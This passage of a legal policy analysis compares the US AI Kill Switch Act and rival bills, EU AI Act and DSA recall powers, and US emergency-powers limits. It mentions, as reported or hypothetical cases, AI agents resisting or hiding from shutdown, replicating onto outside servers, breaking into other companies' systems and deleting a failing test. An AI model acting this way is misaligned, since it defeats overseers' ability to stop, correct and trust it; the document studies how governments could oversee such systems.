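The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It covers a company that runs such a system, offers it to others through an online service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. An interviewee in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* pointed out that few companies would reach that figure. A cloud provider or software firm that earned enough from someone else's model would also be covered.

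The revenue test could exempt a new model until the year after its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so it earned nothing from that model in 2025. If each model counts as a separate technology, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before January 2027. A court might treat all of Anthropic's models as one technology, but the $100 million test seems to apply to each system separately. The bill also excludes models used only within a company, and probably developers that publish a model's weights without running a service.

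The Secretary could close these gaps by updating the definitions of the companies and systems the bill covers, which the Secretary would have to do within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. This power resembles a Henry VIII power on a smaller scale. The same official would give the orders and help decide who had to obey them. The bill lists factors to consider, such as the burden on small businesses and the need to cover companies whose work matters for national security, but it also includes any other factor the Secretary finds relevant.

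### The duty to prepare

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security. Within 90 days, the agency would have to make rules requiring each company to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from answering requests;
- end users' access to it;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use;
- shut the system down.

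According to Rep. Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), companies would also have to be able to throttle, or slow down, a system. But the bill itself directs the agency only to "consider" requiring graded measures, including slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving the people who depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It is strange that the bill makes these measures optional and full shutdown compulsory, since they would do the most to protect a hospital.

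The timetable is also a little odd. The agency would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, but its binding rules would be due three months earlier.

Requiring the four abilities may add little for a model that runs only on a company's own computers. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide within an evening, though no law required it to have that ability. The requirement would matter more for a company that had neglected its shutdown procedures or never tested them. It would not solve the problem in the invented Porter case, where agents had started copies of themselves on servers the developer did not control.

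Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, which is too slow to help officials decide whether to give an emergency order. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, also allows 15 days for most serious incidents, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What would justify an order

The Secretary could give an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines four kinds:

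- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario".

The second of these is hard to meet, and the last is very easy. A loss-of-control scenario is one in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill mentions cases such as a system getting access to its own weights without permission, but these are only examples, like the list of powers in the British Act of 2004. The definition does not require anyone to have been harmed. If a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a fault and the agent deletes the test that reveals it, the agent has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended,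 and the Secretary could call that a loss of control.

The requirement that an order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident should prevent a drastic response to something so minor. This is better than the British last-resort clause, which had no such rule. But the order has to be proportionate only to the incident. The agency would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules on preparation, but the bill does not place the same duty on the Secretary who gives an order.

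The definition is broad, but it may not cover either of the events that the sponsors cited. One was the break-in at Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the break-in began during a test and used a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems offered to third parties. Lieu could answer that an agent is no longer in a test once it has reached another company's computers, but it is harder to see how the bill would cover the unreleased model.

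The other event was the discovery in June of a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The concern was that the model might obey the wrong people, which is not obviously a loss of control. No one had died, and there was no sign of $100 million in damage. The Secretary also could not act on risk alone, because the incident must already have occurred. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, says in Lieu's press release that the government could act when a system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill mentions credible risk only in the part about what companies should be able to do. In another case like Fable 5's, officials might well fall back on export law.

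### Who decides, and for how long

The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Only Homeland Security could give an order, and the other two officials could not veto it, although *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes the bill as authorising all three to step in. The president would not have to declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act first.

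An order "may include" any of the four measures that companies must be able to carry out. That wording probably lets the Secretary order something else, such as a change in how the model answers certain questions. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, tell users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied, which the agency would then check.

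Preserving the weights keeps a shutdown reversible, and telling users makes it harder to make a change in secret. But the bill does not require anyone to explain the reasons, and it exempts from freedom of information laws the non-public information that companies submit.

The bill sets no expiry date for an order, does not require periodic review, and provides no procedure for lifting the order once the danger has passed. The table applies the bill's deadlines to the moment when Anthropic received the real export order in June.

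| Step | Deadline in the bill | For an order at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Company asks the Secretary to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | 5:21 p.m. on Sunday 14 June |
| Secretary answers | Five days after the request | 19 June, if the company used its full 48 hours |
| Company asks a court to review the order | 60 days after the order | 11 August |
| Court rules | None | Open |
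| Secretary reports to Congress | None | Open |
| Order ends | None | Open |

The company would have to obey while the Secretary reconsidered, and the bill would treat no answer within the five days as a refusal. A weekend is very little time to assemble technical evidence, and the Secretary would be reviewing their own decision. The company could apparently go straight to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit instead, which hears many challenges to federal agencies.

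The right to go to that court is a safeguard, but the bill does not specify how closely judges should examine the Secretary's decision. They would probably apply the usual test for federal agencies, which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's legal powers. They could also suspend an order while reviewing it, since the bill rules out automatic suspension only during the Secretary's own reconsideration.

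The 60-day limit on challenging an order is a problem when the order lasts longer than that. A shutdown might be clearly justified in June but pointless by October because the developer has fixed the fault. By then the developer could no longer challenge the original order. It would have to ask the Secretary to lift the order, and perhaps argue in court that a refusal was a new decision that it could challenge.

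Only the company that received the order would have an express right to go to court. Legion, the legal technology firm that sued over the suspension of Fable 5, was a customer. Judges might let a customer sue under general administrative law, or might conclude that Congress meant to exclude them.

Congress would receive a report on the incident, the order and the company, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not provide for a vote. To end an order against the president's wishes, Congress would have to pass an Act and probably override a veto, which takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In Britain, by contrast, emergency regulations lapse if either House fails to approve them.

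A company could pay up to $2 million for each day it violated the bill, for example by not maintaining a means of shutdown, and up to $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. At the higher maximum, 25 days of violations would cost $500 million, equal to the minimum annual revenue a company must earn from the system to fall under the bill. The agency would have to hold a hearing before imposing a penalty, and a company that corrected a trivial or technical violation within 30 days would pay nothing. The Attorney General could also sue the company.

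### The case for the bill and against it

Lieu and Moran argue mainly that no law requires the developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down. Their press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 per cent of voters supported such a requirement. That figure concerns the duty on companies, and voters might be less supportive of letting a government official order a shutdown. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", meaning that customers will trust AI with more important work if they know someone can stop it.

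The sponsors' stronger argument, made in the press release, is that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic's models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the June order "chaotic" and thought it might be a preview of how the administration would regulate AI. A power with published conditions and a named court is an improvement on a confidential letter sent on a Friday afternoon.

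But H.R. 9917 would amend only the Homeland Security Act, so the Commerce Department could still send export letters. An administration that found the bill's conditions inconvenient could use the law with fewer, as British ministers did in 2020 when they used public health law instead of the Civil Contingencies Act. Adding a sentence that makes the bill's procedure the only way to shut down a model in an emergency would help a good deal, but it would need careful drafting to leave ordinary export controls intact.

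Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier criticise kill switch proposals more generally in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Lawfare, October 2026). They argue that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. H.R. 9917 answers the first question adequately by naming one official, but it answers the other two less well. The Secretary can redefine which systems the bill covers, and the definition of loss of control is so broad that the decision would depend almost entirely on what seemed proportionate.

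Other critics think the switch itself would be dangerous. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue this in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They imagine an AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers, and call such scenarios good science fiction but bad policy. An opinion article in CyberScoop objects that the bill would build "a point of failure" into technology on which banks, power grids and water systems will depend.

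As with the shutdown equipment in the British clause, this danger is greatest if the government holds a remote control. H.R. 9917 leaves the controls with the company, whose staff would carry out the Secretary's order. An attacker who broke into a developer's systems could probably do great damage even if the law required no shutdown procedure. The critics have a stronger argument about dependence, which is another reason to make the backup measures compulsory.

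Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, prefers mandatory monitoring. Giella quotes him as saying that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down". The break-in at Hugging Face makes the first part of that claim hard to maintain, because an agent got into another company's computers, but it is not evidence that AI systems can't be shut down. Monitoring would be useful whatever Congress decided about shutdowns, since the Secretary could hardly judge what was proportionate without it.

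### Other bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several other ways to control dangerous models. The least ambitious, the AI Emergency Button Act from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, would have required developers to build in a way for people to shut a system down. The Senate blocked it in September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Republican Mike Lawler and the Democrat Josh Gottheimer, would have the government's standards institute write guidelines for identifying AI agents and their operators, and for revoking an agent's access. Such guidelines might help more than a shutdown order in a case like Porter's, where the difficulty was finding the agents.

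Three larger bills would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* on 4 December.

| Proposal | Who decides | What the government could stop | When it could act | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Systems that large companies offer to others | After a covered incident | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
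| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | Models that fail safety standards or seem unacceptably dangerous | Emergency orders almost as soon as the Act passed; most other measures after 18 months | Discussion draft by two Democrats and a Republican |
| MONITOR Act | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models without approval | Before release | Introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
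| FRONTIER Act, July version | Secretary of Commerce | Development, release or internal use of a model | On a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Since revised by Lori Trahan, a Democrat |

The draft SAFE AI Act, from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gained new capabilities. Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is that most of these provisions would not take effect for 18 months. The delay also means that for more than a year the Secretary of Commerce could halt a model without the evaluators whose evidence might show whether a halt was necessary.

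The MONITOR Act relies mainly on a licence that companies would need before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. The licence would restrict a model before many people depended on it, as the limited release of GPT-5.6 did in June. But testers can miss a fault, and new dangers can appear after release, so a licence does not remove the need for a power to intervene later.

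The July version of the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, had a tighter test for emergency orders than H.R. 9917. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would need a written finding of "imminent catastrophic risk", though the Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. A written finding gives a court something definite to examine. Because the test covers imminent risk, officials would not have to wait for ten deaths, and they could also issue orders covering models that a company had kept for its own use. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also defined acceptable safety by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, a comparison that Lieu's bill does not include.

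In all these proposals an official would act first, and a company would have to go to court afterwards. H.R. 9917 names the court that would hear the challenge. American law lets companies challenge a federal agency's final orders unless Congress has ruled that out, so a developer could probably challenge a Commerce Department order in court even if the Act did not provide for it. Such a challenge is slower and less certain than requiring a judge to confirm an order within a few days.

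None of the three Commerce bills would now override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu accepts federal rules that set a minimum for the states but would reject rules that set a maximum.

He wants Congress to pass H.R. 9917 in the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the start of the new Congress in January. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. The sponsors' chances may be better in January, because Democrats will control both chambers and House Democrats have elected Lieu to their fourth most senior post. However, Giella notes that President Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. A bill with Republican sponsors, such as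 H.R. 9917 or the SAFE AI Act, might have the best prospects.

### The government's dispute with Anthropic

The sponsors of H.R. 9917 assume that a Secretary would use the power in good faith. A dispute in early 2026 gives some reason to doubt that every official would. According to Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026), the Pentagon had demanded that Anthropic lift all its safeguards on military use of its model Claude. Anthropic refused because it did not want Claude used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement.

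At the end of February, President Trump directed the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Defense Secretary, labelled the company a supply chain risk. The label comes from government purchasing law and also restricts what military contractors may use in their work for the Pentagon. Officials had never applied it to a US-based company, according to Gizmodo. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off* describes the statute as historically reserved for foreign adversaries such as the Chinese company Huawei.

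The Pentagon could reasonably object to a supplier deciding which lawful operations its software would support, but it only had to end the contract and buy from someone else. The designation instead treated a disagreement over contract terms as a risk that the company would sabotage American systems. Dean Ball, who had helped write the administration's own AI plan in 2025, called the designation "attempted corporate murder". Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, questioned whether "careful analysis or political considerations" were driving the decision.

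In March the administration issued draft guidelines for government contracts that, according to Tech Policy Press, would make every AI company working with the federal government give up the same safeguards or lose its largest customer. Applying the rule to every company could count in the government's favour, since that is fairer than punishing one. But the draft came only after the punishment, and companies were likely to interpret it in that light.

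Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the blacklisting, finding that it was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, which the First Amendment protects. The company separately challenged a designation under another procurement law in the District of Columbia Circuit, which declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. These early rulings did not finally settle whether the government had acted lawfully.

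The second ruling is directly relevant to H.R. 9917 because the bill would send companies to the same court. A company might have a good case against a shutdown order and still have to obey it for months, particularly if the judges were reluctant to interfere in a matter of national security before hearing the full argument.

The dispute is good evidence that an administration may use a power meant for foreign enemies against an American company that has annoyed it. It is weaker evidence about shutdown orders, because procurement law only let the government stop buying Claude and restrict its own contractors, and everyone else could keep using it. An order to shut down a public model would harm millions of customers, many of them voters and businesses with no part in the dispute. That harm might make officials more cautious, but it would also make the threat of an order more powerful.

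The export order in June looks at least as much like a hurried response to a security worry as a continuation of the dispute. Amazon had reported a specific flaw, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of its own new model that month, and officials lifted the order after 18 days. Suspicion of a grudge is still natural, because the government was dealing with the same company less than four months after the dispute.

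A hostile Secretary could use H.R. 9917's reporting requirement to single out a company. Every large developer would have to report its covered incidents, and the bill defines loss of control so broadly that most would probably have something to report. The Secretary could then act against one company and overlook similar incidents at its rivals. That company would find retaliation harder to prove than Anthropic did in California, because the government could point to a real incident that the company had reported.

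## European Union powers to restrict or recall AI models

The European Union already has powers like those Britain and the United States are debating, and gives them to regulators rather than ministers. Under the AI Act of 2024, which applies directly in every member state, regulators can have a dangerous AI model or system taken off the market. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can require the largest online platforms and search engines to respond to a crisis. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have used either power to restrict an AI product.

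### From a warning to a recall

The Commission supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. Its AI Office does the daily work. Until August 2026 the Office could deal with developers only informally, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, but since 2 August it has been able to compel them.

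The strictest duties fall on developers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, these developers must address dangers including loss of control and cyberattacks.

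A case might begin with the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts serving two-year terms. Under Article 90 of the AI Act, if a majority of them suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level, they can send the AI Office an alert with the facts and their reasons. The Office does not have to act on the alert, and it can also act without one.

The Office can then ask the developer for its safety documents and other information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose, its legal basis, a deadline and the fines for a false answer. Under *Article 92*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Office can test the model itself if the answers are insufficient or it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives, and it can demand access to the source code and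 bring in outside experts. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July.

Finally, *Article 93* of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its basic duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Broadly, withdrawing a product stops new supply, while recalling it also disables what customers already have. The Commission cannot itself switch off a model, but it can fine a developer that ignores the request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

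The Act does not make clear what the Commission must show before it requests a recall. The Commission can require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a recall, the harshest measure, the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, this would let the Commission recall a model that it had never evaluated and whose developer had broken no rule. A court would probably reject that reading, because the Act's explanatory recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, treats a recall as a way of enforcing the developer's duties, and because EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately.

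The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. The American suspension of Fable 5 ended similarly, with a new filter, but Anthropic's promise did not have this legal force.

Developers also have the procedural rights that EU law gives to makers of ordinary products. The Commission must state the exact grounds for a measure and normally give the developer at least ten working days to reply. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the measure.

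### Requests for information since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its commissioner responsible for technology, said it had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them (Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026).

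*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. It became public in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about two incidents from the summer: the break-in at Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The EU AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

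Lawyers doubt that the Act reaches this far, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before their release, and the OpenAI agent was partly running on such a model. The Commission could answer that the incident also raises doubts about models OpenAI has already released. But models that reached the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026).

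Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). He wanted the Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint is reasonable, because a power to recall a model does little good in an emergency if the regulator learns of the danger only when the public does.

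### National authorities and AI systems

Different rules cover AI systems, the finished products that people use. National authorities do much of the enforcement, using a procedure similar to the one for unsafe toys and machinery.

Under *Article 79* of the EU's AI Act, an authority that has good reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If it does not, the authority must order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days. If the company does not do enough, the authority must restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states.

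Other member states and the Commission then have three months to object to the ban, or 30 days if the system breaks one of the AI Act's outright prohibitions. If nobody objects, the ban counts as justified and other member states must take suitable measures too. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the ban is justified.

Suppose the French authority finds on Monday 11 January 2027 that an app breaks a prohibition. It could give the company until 1 February to fix the app, which is the maximum of 15 working days. If the company did nothing, and the authority banned the app and notified everyone on 2 February, other countries could object until 4 March. In an emergency, the authority could give the company only one day to fix the app.

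Under Article 79, a national ban is deemed justified if other countries don't object, whereas emergency regulations under the British Act of 2004 lapse unless Parliament approves them. The Article 79 rule is reasonable for a product that breaks the law, but it would be a poor one for a temporary emergency.

The main weakness of Article 79 is that an authority must find a breach of the AI Act before it can act. Article 82 partly addresses this by letting authorities act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. The European Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified.

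However, the digital omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems until December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. It left Articles 79 and 93 unchanged. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text.

For now, authorities can use Article 79 mainly against systems that break a prohibition or the transparency rules. If the invented Porter agents began cancelling operations in Lyon, the French authority might have no breach to rely on. Article 82 would probably not help either, because the rules that define a high-risk system do not yet apply.

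The omnibus also added prohibitions that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse material, if that is their purpose or they lack reasonable safeguards against it. Grok's behaviour in January 2026 might well have broken these prohibitions had they been in force.

But the AI Office, rather than a national authority, would handle a case like Grok's. The omnibus made it solely responsible for most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and for AI built into the largest platforms. The Office must send a company preliminary findings before deciding that it has broken the rules. It must tell national authorities before it bans a system from their markets, and publish any decision that a company has broken the Act. It can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover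 for each day a company fails to comply.

These safeguards are more detailed than the ones for models. Article 93 itself does not require the Commission to publish a request to recall a model, although recalling the model could disable thousands of products that other companies had built on it.

### The crisis mechanism in the Digital Services Act

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Article 36*, applies only to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It defines a crisis as "extraordinary circumstances" that seriously threaten public security or public health across the EU or a large part of it. The law's recitals give armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples.

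The Commission can act only on a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, in which each member state's regulator has one vote. It can then require a company to do one or more of the following:

- assess whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, or is likely to;
- choose and apply measures to prevent or limit that contribution;
- report on the results.

During an epidemic, for example, the Commission might require a search company to assess whether its answers recommended a dangerous treatment. The company would then choose how to respond, perhaps by adding warnings, ranking official advice higher or blocking certain answers. The Commission could make the company review measures that were ineffective or excessive, but could not use Article 36 to order a shutdown.

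The Commission's requirements must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and can last at most three months. The Commission can extend them by up to three more months if the Board recommends it. The article does not expressly rule out a second extension, or a new decision about the same crisis. The Commission must publish its decision and report to the Board at least monthly. It must also report to the European Parliament and member states' governments once a year, and again three months after the crisis ends, but neither votes on the decision.

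These limits resulted from a dispute late in the negotiations. The DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* says the mechanism entered the draft law in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the EU's ban on the Russian state broadcasters RT and Sputnik. In April, 38 civil-society groups objected that the Commission could "unilaterally declare an EU-wide state of emergency", define a crisis almost as it liked and keep restrictions in place for years. Access Now's *Civil Society To EU* called the addition a "last-minute scramble" that threatened free expression.

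The final law included the Board's role and the three-month limit. The groups had less success with the definition of a crisis. The DSA Observatory complained that the definition remained vague and could cover "emerging conflicts", so the Commission might act before any harm occurred. A power to prevent harm has to be usable before the harm occurs, but "emerging conflicts" could describe many of the situations that Europe's foreign policy deals with.

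The Commission appears never to have used Article 36. After the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, it issued a non-binding recommendation on handling illegal content online (European Commission, *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2023/2425*, 2023). It could not have used Article 36 then, because the Board did not yet exist.

An AI chatbot can fall under Article 36 if it counts as a large enough search engine or is part of a platform the law already covers, as Grok is part of X. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The extra duties begin four months after the company receives notice, so the Commission cannot use Article 36 against ChatGPT until about January 2027.

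Even then, the article may cover only part of ChatGPT. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that people mostly use ChatGPT to chat with the model, often without web search. They think the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. OpenAI could dispute this, particularly if the Commission wanted changes to answers that involved no search. Article 36 would not cover Porter at all, because office software is neither a search engine nor an online platform.

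### A regulator or a minister

| | AI Act, Article 93 | AI Act, Article 79 | Digital Services Act, Article 36 | British Act of 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | National authority | Commission, if the Board recommends it | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister |
| How fast | No minimum time in an urgent case | Company has up to 15 working days, then a national ban | After the Board votes | Same day |
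| Reasons given | To the company | To the company, the Commission and other countries | In a published decision | A public statement that the conditions are met |
| Time limit | None | None fixed in the article | Three months, plus up to three more | 30 days for each set of regulations |
| Courts | EU courts | National courts | EU courts | British courts |

Regulators can act quickly without a minister, which weakens the usual argument that emergency powers should go to a minister for the sake of speed. Italy's privacy regulator got ChatGPT blocked in 2023 without one, and Article 93 would let the Commission move quickly in an urgent case. Regulators are slow mainly when they must prove a breach before acting. Letting them issue a short provisional order on strong evidence of danger would remove much of that delay.

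A minister's wider reach is harder to match. Under the 2004 Act, a minister could give orders to Porter's host, internet providers, banks and hospitals in a single document. The AI Office deals mainly with the company that made the product, so a recall might not stop copies of Porter on rented servers. A minister can also act when no company has broken a rule, and can weigh the harm a shutdown would do to patients against the danger of leaving the system running. Members of Parliament can question the minister the same week.

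The main argument for a regulator is the work it can do before an emergency. It can collect documents, test models and learn whom to call, which British ministers could not do under the 2004 Act. It also applies published duties to every company, so an official who wanted to punish one developer, as the Pentagon seems to have wanted to punish Anthropic, would have to cite one of those duties and give the company a hearing. The official could still enforce the rules selectively, but other companies' records would make this easier to expose.

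The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, but the AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members are politicians nominated by national governments. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, and might hesitate to recall an American model during talks. A separate agency would be better protected from that pressure, but also harder for voters to remove.

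Judges can review both British emergency regulations and European recalls. A developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul a recall, and to suspend it in the meantime. Because the word used in Article 93 is "request", the Commission might argue that there was no binding decision to challenge, but the threat of a fine makes that argument weak. A full judgment often takes more than a year. British emergency regulations would have lapsed long before then, but a European recall could still be in force, so winning the case would at least allow the developer to put its model back on the market.

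A regulator is the better choice when a company can fix or withdraw a dangerous product, as with Grok and probably Fable 5. A minister is more useful when many organisations have to act within hours, as in Porter's case, and would do better with a regulator's records of who was using the system.

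## Whether expiry dates, votes and courts restrain emergency powers

Critics of emergency powers usually ask for an expiry date, a vote in the legislature, a narrower scope or a judge's ruling. American and Canadian emergency laws have included these limits for decades, and some versions have worked much better than others.

### Yearly expiry in the United States

In the early 1970s the United States had four states of emergency in force, the oldest of which President Roosevelt had declared over the banking crisis of 1933. No president had ended any of them. Ackerman (2004), in *The Emergency Constitution*, notes that President Truman's 1950 declaration, made over the Korean War, even became the legal basis for an embargo on Cuba.

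Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which cancelled the old emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president can still declare an emergency alone, and the Act does not define "emergency". A declaration lets the president use special powers in more than a hundred other laws, but he must name the ones he intends to use. The emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice renewing it. In 1975, members of Congress had rejected a much stricter rule that would have ended every emergency after 30 days unless Congress voted to extend it.

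The person who holds the power therefore also decides whether it expires. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists 89 emergencies up to the end of July 2025, of which 45 were still in force in June 2026. President Carter declared the oldest in November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and President Trump renewed it 46 years later.

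These figures make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, armed groups or drug traffickers. A president could fairly say that policy towards North Korea needs a lasting legal basis, but that is a reason to pass a permanent sanctions law, which Congress would have to debate.

The yearly renewal deadline occasionally ends an emergency. One declared over the 2009 flu pandemic seems to have lapsed because nobody renewed it. Another, over Iran's oil industry, technically lapsed for two months in 2018 because the White House was late with the notice. The president then renewed it, and it is still in force.

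### How Congress lost its simple veto

Under the 1976 Act, Congress could at first end an emergency by a majority vote in each House, without the president's consent. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without sending the measure to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act in 1985 to comply, so it now needs a two-thirds vote in each House to end an emergency if the president vetoes the measure.

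The 1985 change decided the outcome in 2019. Congress had refused to give President Trump most of the money he wanted for a wall on the Mexican border, so he declared an emergency to take the money from military building projects. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate voted 59 to 41. Under the original rule, those votes would have ended it within a month of his declaration. Instead, Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Weitzman (2021) argues that the 1985 change destroyed the Act's basic usefulness.

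Congress has ended one emergency, the one over Covid-19, in April 2023. That emergency had lasted more than three years, and Joe Biden had already planned to end it about a month later. Biden opposed the resolution but signed it. Because he had opposed it, the Heritage Foundation (2023), a conservative think tank, saw the vote as a sign that members of both parties wanted to rein in the president.

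The length of the deadline seems to matter less than who has to act before it. Emergency regulations under the British Act of 2004 can last 30 days, but lapse within a week of reaching Parliament if members do nothing. An American emergency continues if Congress does nothing, and usually even if Congress objects.

### What American judges have limited

Most of these emergencies rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president block property and restrict dealings with foreigners. Courts have rarely questioned whether an emergency exists but have been more willing to examine what the Act allows a president to do in response.

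In 2019 Trump declared an emergency over foreign threats to communications technology, and in August 2020 he used it to ban business with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. Federal judges blocked the restrictions that autumn because the 1977 Act does not let a president stop people from exchanging "informational materials" such as films and news. The developer of a foreign chatbot might well make the same argument. The rulings did not affect the emergency itself, which Trump renewed in May 2026.

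The ruling on tariffs had much larger effects. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and used the 1977 Act to tax imports from almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act does not authorise tariffs (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). The majority reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them, which the Constitution gives to Congress. By then the government had collected more than $130 billion in tariffs, according to the Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*.

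Trump obeyed the ruling and issued an order ending the tariffs the same day. Within hours he also imposed new ones under a 1974 trade law, which caps such tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling therefore moved him from a power with no effective time limit to one with a strict limit. It did not end the emergencies, and the Brennan Center's list shows that he renewed the one over trade deficits on 24 March.

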